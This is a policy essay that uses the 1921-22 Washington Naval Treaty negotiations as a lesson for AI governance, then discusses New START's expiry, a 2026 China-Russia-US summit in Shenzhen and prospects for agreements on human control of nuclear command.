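The naval conference that opened in Washington in November 1921 had to deal with both problems. The United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably pay for them. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised the delegates on the first day by listing the ships each navy should scrap. He proposed basing the limits on existing strength, which gave Japan six tons of battleships for every ten American or British tons.

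The treaty of February 1922 set these ceilings for battleships and battlecruisers:

| Country | Tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Japan had asked for 10 to 7. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender, because it would lose strength crossing the Pacific. By this rule, Japan could defend itself at 10 to 7, when the American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger, but not at 10 to 6, when it would be 67 per cent stronger.

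The Americans were reading Japan's instructions. A codebreaking office in New York under Herbert Yardley, which the State and War departments funded together, had broken the Japanese diplomatic codes. On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. The delegates were to try for a ratio of 10 to 6.5, but could accept 10 to 6 if they got a guarantee against new fortifications in the Pacific.

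Hughes could therefore refuse 10 to 6.5 without much fear that the Japanese would leave the talks. He held out, and in December Japan accepted 10 to 6. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Japan made a similar promise about several of its own islands, and kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap.

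The gain from this success was limited, although Yardley later made much of it. At 10 to 7, Japan would have had 367,500 tons, which is 52,500 more than it got, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. At 10 to 6.5, the difference would have been less than one such battleship. Hughes had proposed 10 to 6 before he saw the cable and might have insisted on it anyway. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also thought that Japan could not afford to race the United States. Hughes learned from the intelligence how firmly he could hold his position, but to get the result he still had to make the promise on bases, which the US Navy disliked.

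Hughes also had to address American fears that Britain and Japan would combine against the United States. The two had been allies since 1902, and on the treaty's scale their fleets together would have outweighed the American fleet by 8 to 5. Washington wanted the alliance to end, and in December 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan and France signed a separate treaty that replaced it with a promise to consult. This reassured the Americans but left Japan without an ally, facing two larger navies that together outweighed its own by 10 to 3.

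Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. Yardley published his story in 1931, three years before Japan withdrew from the treaty. The book sold well in Japan and strengthened the belief there that the Americans had cheated. The disclosure helped Japanese nationalists, who had hated the ratio from the start, though the ratio would probably have failed anyway.

Negotiators on AI should assume that somebody is reading their messages too. If a delegation writes down its fallback positions, as the Japanese did, the other side may read them and hold out for the last one.

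### New START and China's refusal

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe these limits for another year if Washington did the same, but the two governments never formally agreed to do so. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China.

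Putin said at Valdai that Russia had offered to resume talks on restraining the arms race and had received no answer, according to RIA Novosti's Crimean service. He blamed the United States for leaving all the earlier agreements, but it did not leave New START. That treaty ran its full term, though Russia suspended its own participation in 2023.

China sees itself in Japan's position of 1921, except that it is much further behind. Its 600 or so warheads are about 12 per cent of either rival's total. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, describes Beijing's long-standing demand that Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals substantially before asking China to accept limits. To match China, each would have to give up almost nine in ten of its warheads.

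Trump gave Fox News a more modest version of the Chinese position on the morning of the Shenzhen summit. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that, by his account, the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. The United States would still have five times as many as China. Trump said this was "a hard thing" for him, though he also said a country needs only about ten weapons. If the offer is real, it suggests a bargaining range that nobody has yet explored.

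The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a different way around the ratio, in which all three powers would voluntarily keep to the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher it has, so Beijing could accept the limit without freezing its forces. But Washington would then have 700 against a possible 1,400 for China and Russia together. The proposal also has no inspections, and the Council itself warns that it could become unstable without them.

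### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Putin and Trump met for a little over an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations and planned to produce more refined fuel. They warned the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, not to abuse its jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

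The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on it. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The three leaders set no date for the new dialogue and no limits on weapons. Reuters reports that Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

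The declaration does not mention AI. But Putin told Trump and Xi that Russia was ready to strengthen international cooperation on governing AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). Trump and Xi had discussed military AI in their own meeting that day, but their understanding did not include Putin.

The nuclear point would have been a natural place for the Lima sentence on human control. The United States and China had already agreed to that sentence, so repeating it would have required no new concession from them, and Russia would have been making its first commitment of this kind. The drafts are not public, so the reason for the omission is unclear. Perhaps nobody suggested the sentence, or Moscow may have refused it.

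### Xi's crisis mechanism and the follow-up

Xi also proposed that the three countries "establish crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" to reduce misjudgments. The proposal appears in the Chinese account of his remarks but not in the joint declaration. He did not say publicly who would staff the mechanisms or whether they would cover AI.

The three powers could build on existing arrangements. The United States and Russia notify each other before certain missile launches, as do Russia and China, but the United States and China have no such arrangement. China has rejected calls for a binding agreement, but it evidently sees some use in the practice, since it warned the United States and other countries before missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations recommends a three-way agreement on notifications and a Chinese counterpart to the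 risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. A duty officer in such a centre could also receive a warning about a runaway AI system.

Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said after the summit that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, lowered expectations. He saw no grounds to say that a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control would begin, either with the United States alone or among the three, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, though he allowed that the summit might bring detailed discussion closer. He also thought it rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms were appearing. Those arms could include AI, but he may equally have meant missile defence.

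On 25 November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that the foreign ministries would continue the work begun in Shenzhen. According to the Russian site Life.ru, no three-way consultations on nuclear risk were planned, though the ministries could arrange them. Ushakov's remark is compatible with Ryabkov's, since diplomats can stay in touch without opening formal talks, but neither remark indicates that there will be a meeting on AI.

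The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make cuts before China joins arms control, which was a small, more hopeful sign. But a host may leave out an awkward point, so a working-level diplomat would need to ask Chinese officials whether the omission was deliberate.

### What China and Russia tell each other

Chinese and Russian officials have consulted on military AI, but few public sources describe the talks. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site relaying a South China Morning Post report, describes a meeting, apparently in early 2024, where the two sides compared their views of the technology and the laws that apply to it. A Russian spokesperson said the meeting confirmed "the closeness of the Russian and Chinese approaches". The two sides planned to keep working together, mainly in the Geneva expert group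 on autonomous weapons. In May 2024 Putin and Xi also agreed to consult regularly on AI and open-source technology and to coordinate their positions in international bodies.

Coordination between China and Russia has limits. Russia was isolated when it blocked the protocol on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, and Chinese diplomats did not feel obliged to join it.

Russia and China also cooperate in an area where AI could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a system to warn of missile attacks. If they later used similar software to interpret radar and satellite data, the same fault could mislead both. Washington would have good reason to raise this with them together, though both would be reluctant to discuss how their warning systems work.

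### How the war in Ukraine limits contact

Washington broke off its talks with Moscow on nuclear stability after the invasion of February 2022, having held only three such meetings under Biden. Since then, most senior diplomacy between the two governments has been about the war. American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, and Ryabkov later said no date had been set for the next round, according to the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika. He expected separate American-Russian contacts on what he called irritants, possibly before the end of the year.

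While the three presidents met in Shenzhen, Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner were meeting Ukrainian and European officials in Berlin (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). The envoys could take a proposal on nuclear command to Putin because Trump trusts them, but someone else would have to write it, since neither is an arms-control specialist.

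The greater danger is linkage, in which Russia offers a promise on AI in exchange for American concessions on Ukraine. European governments already fear that Washington will make such concessions to get arms control. This would be a poor trade, because Russia loses little by keeping humans in charge of its missiles and could break its promise without anyone noticing. Congress would also object. Trump's party lost control of it in November, and Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment". A treaty with Moscow would need many Democratic votes.

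A political commitment would not need Senate approval, and the Lima sentence is short enough to add to the next three-way statement without a separate negotiation. For warnings about AI accidents, Washington and Moscow could use the line between their risk reduction centres, which has stayed open throughout the war.
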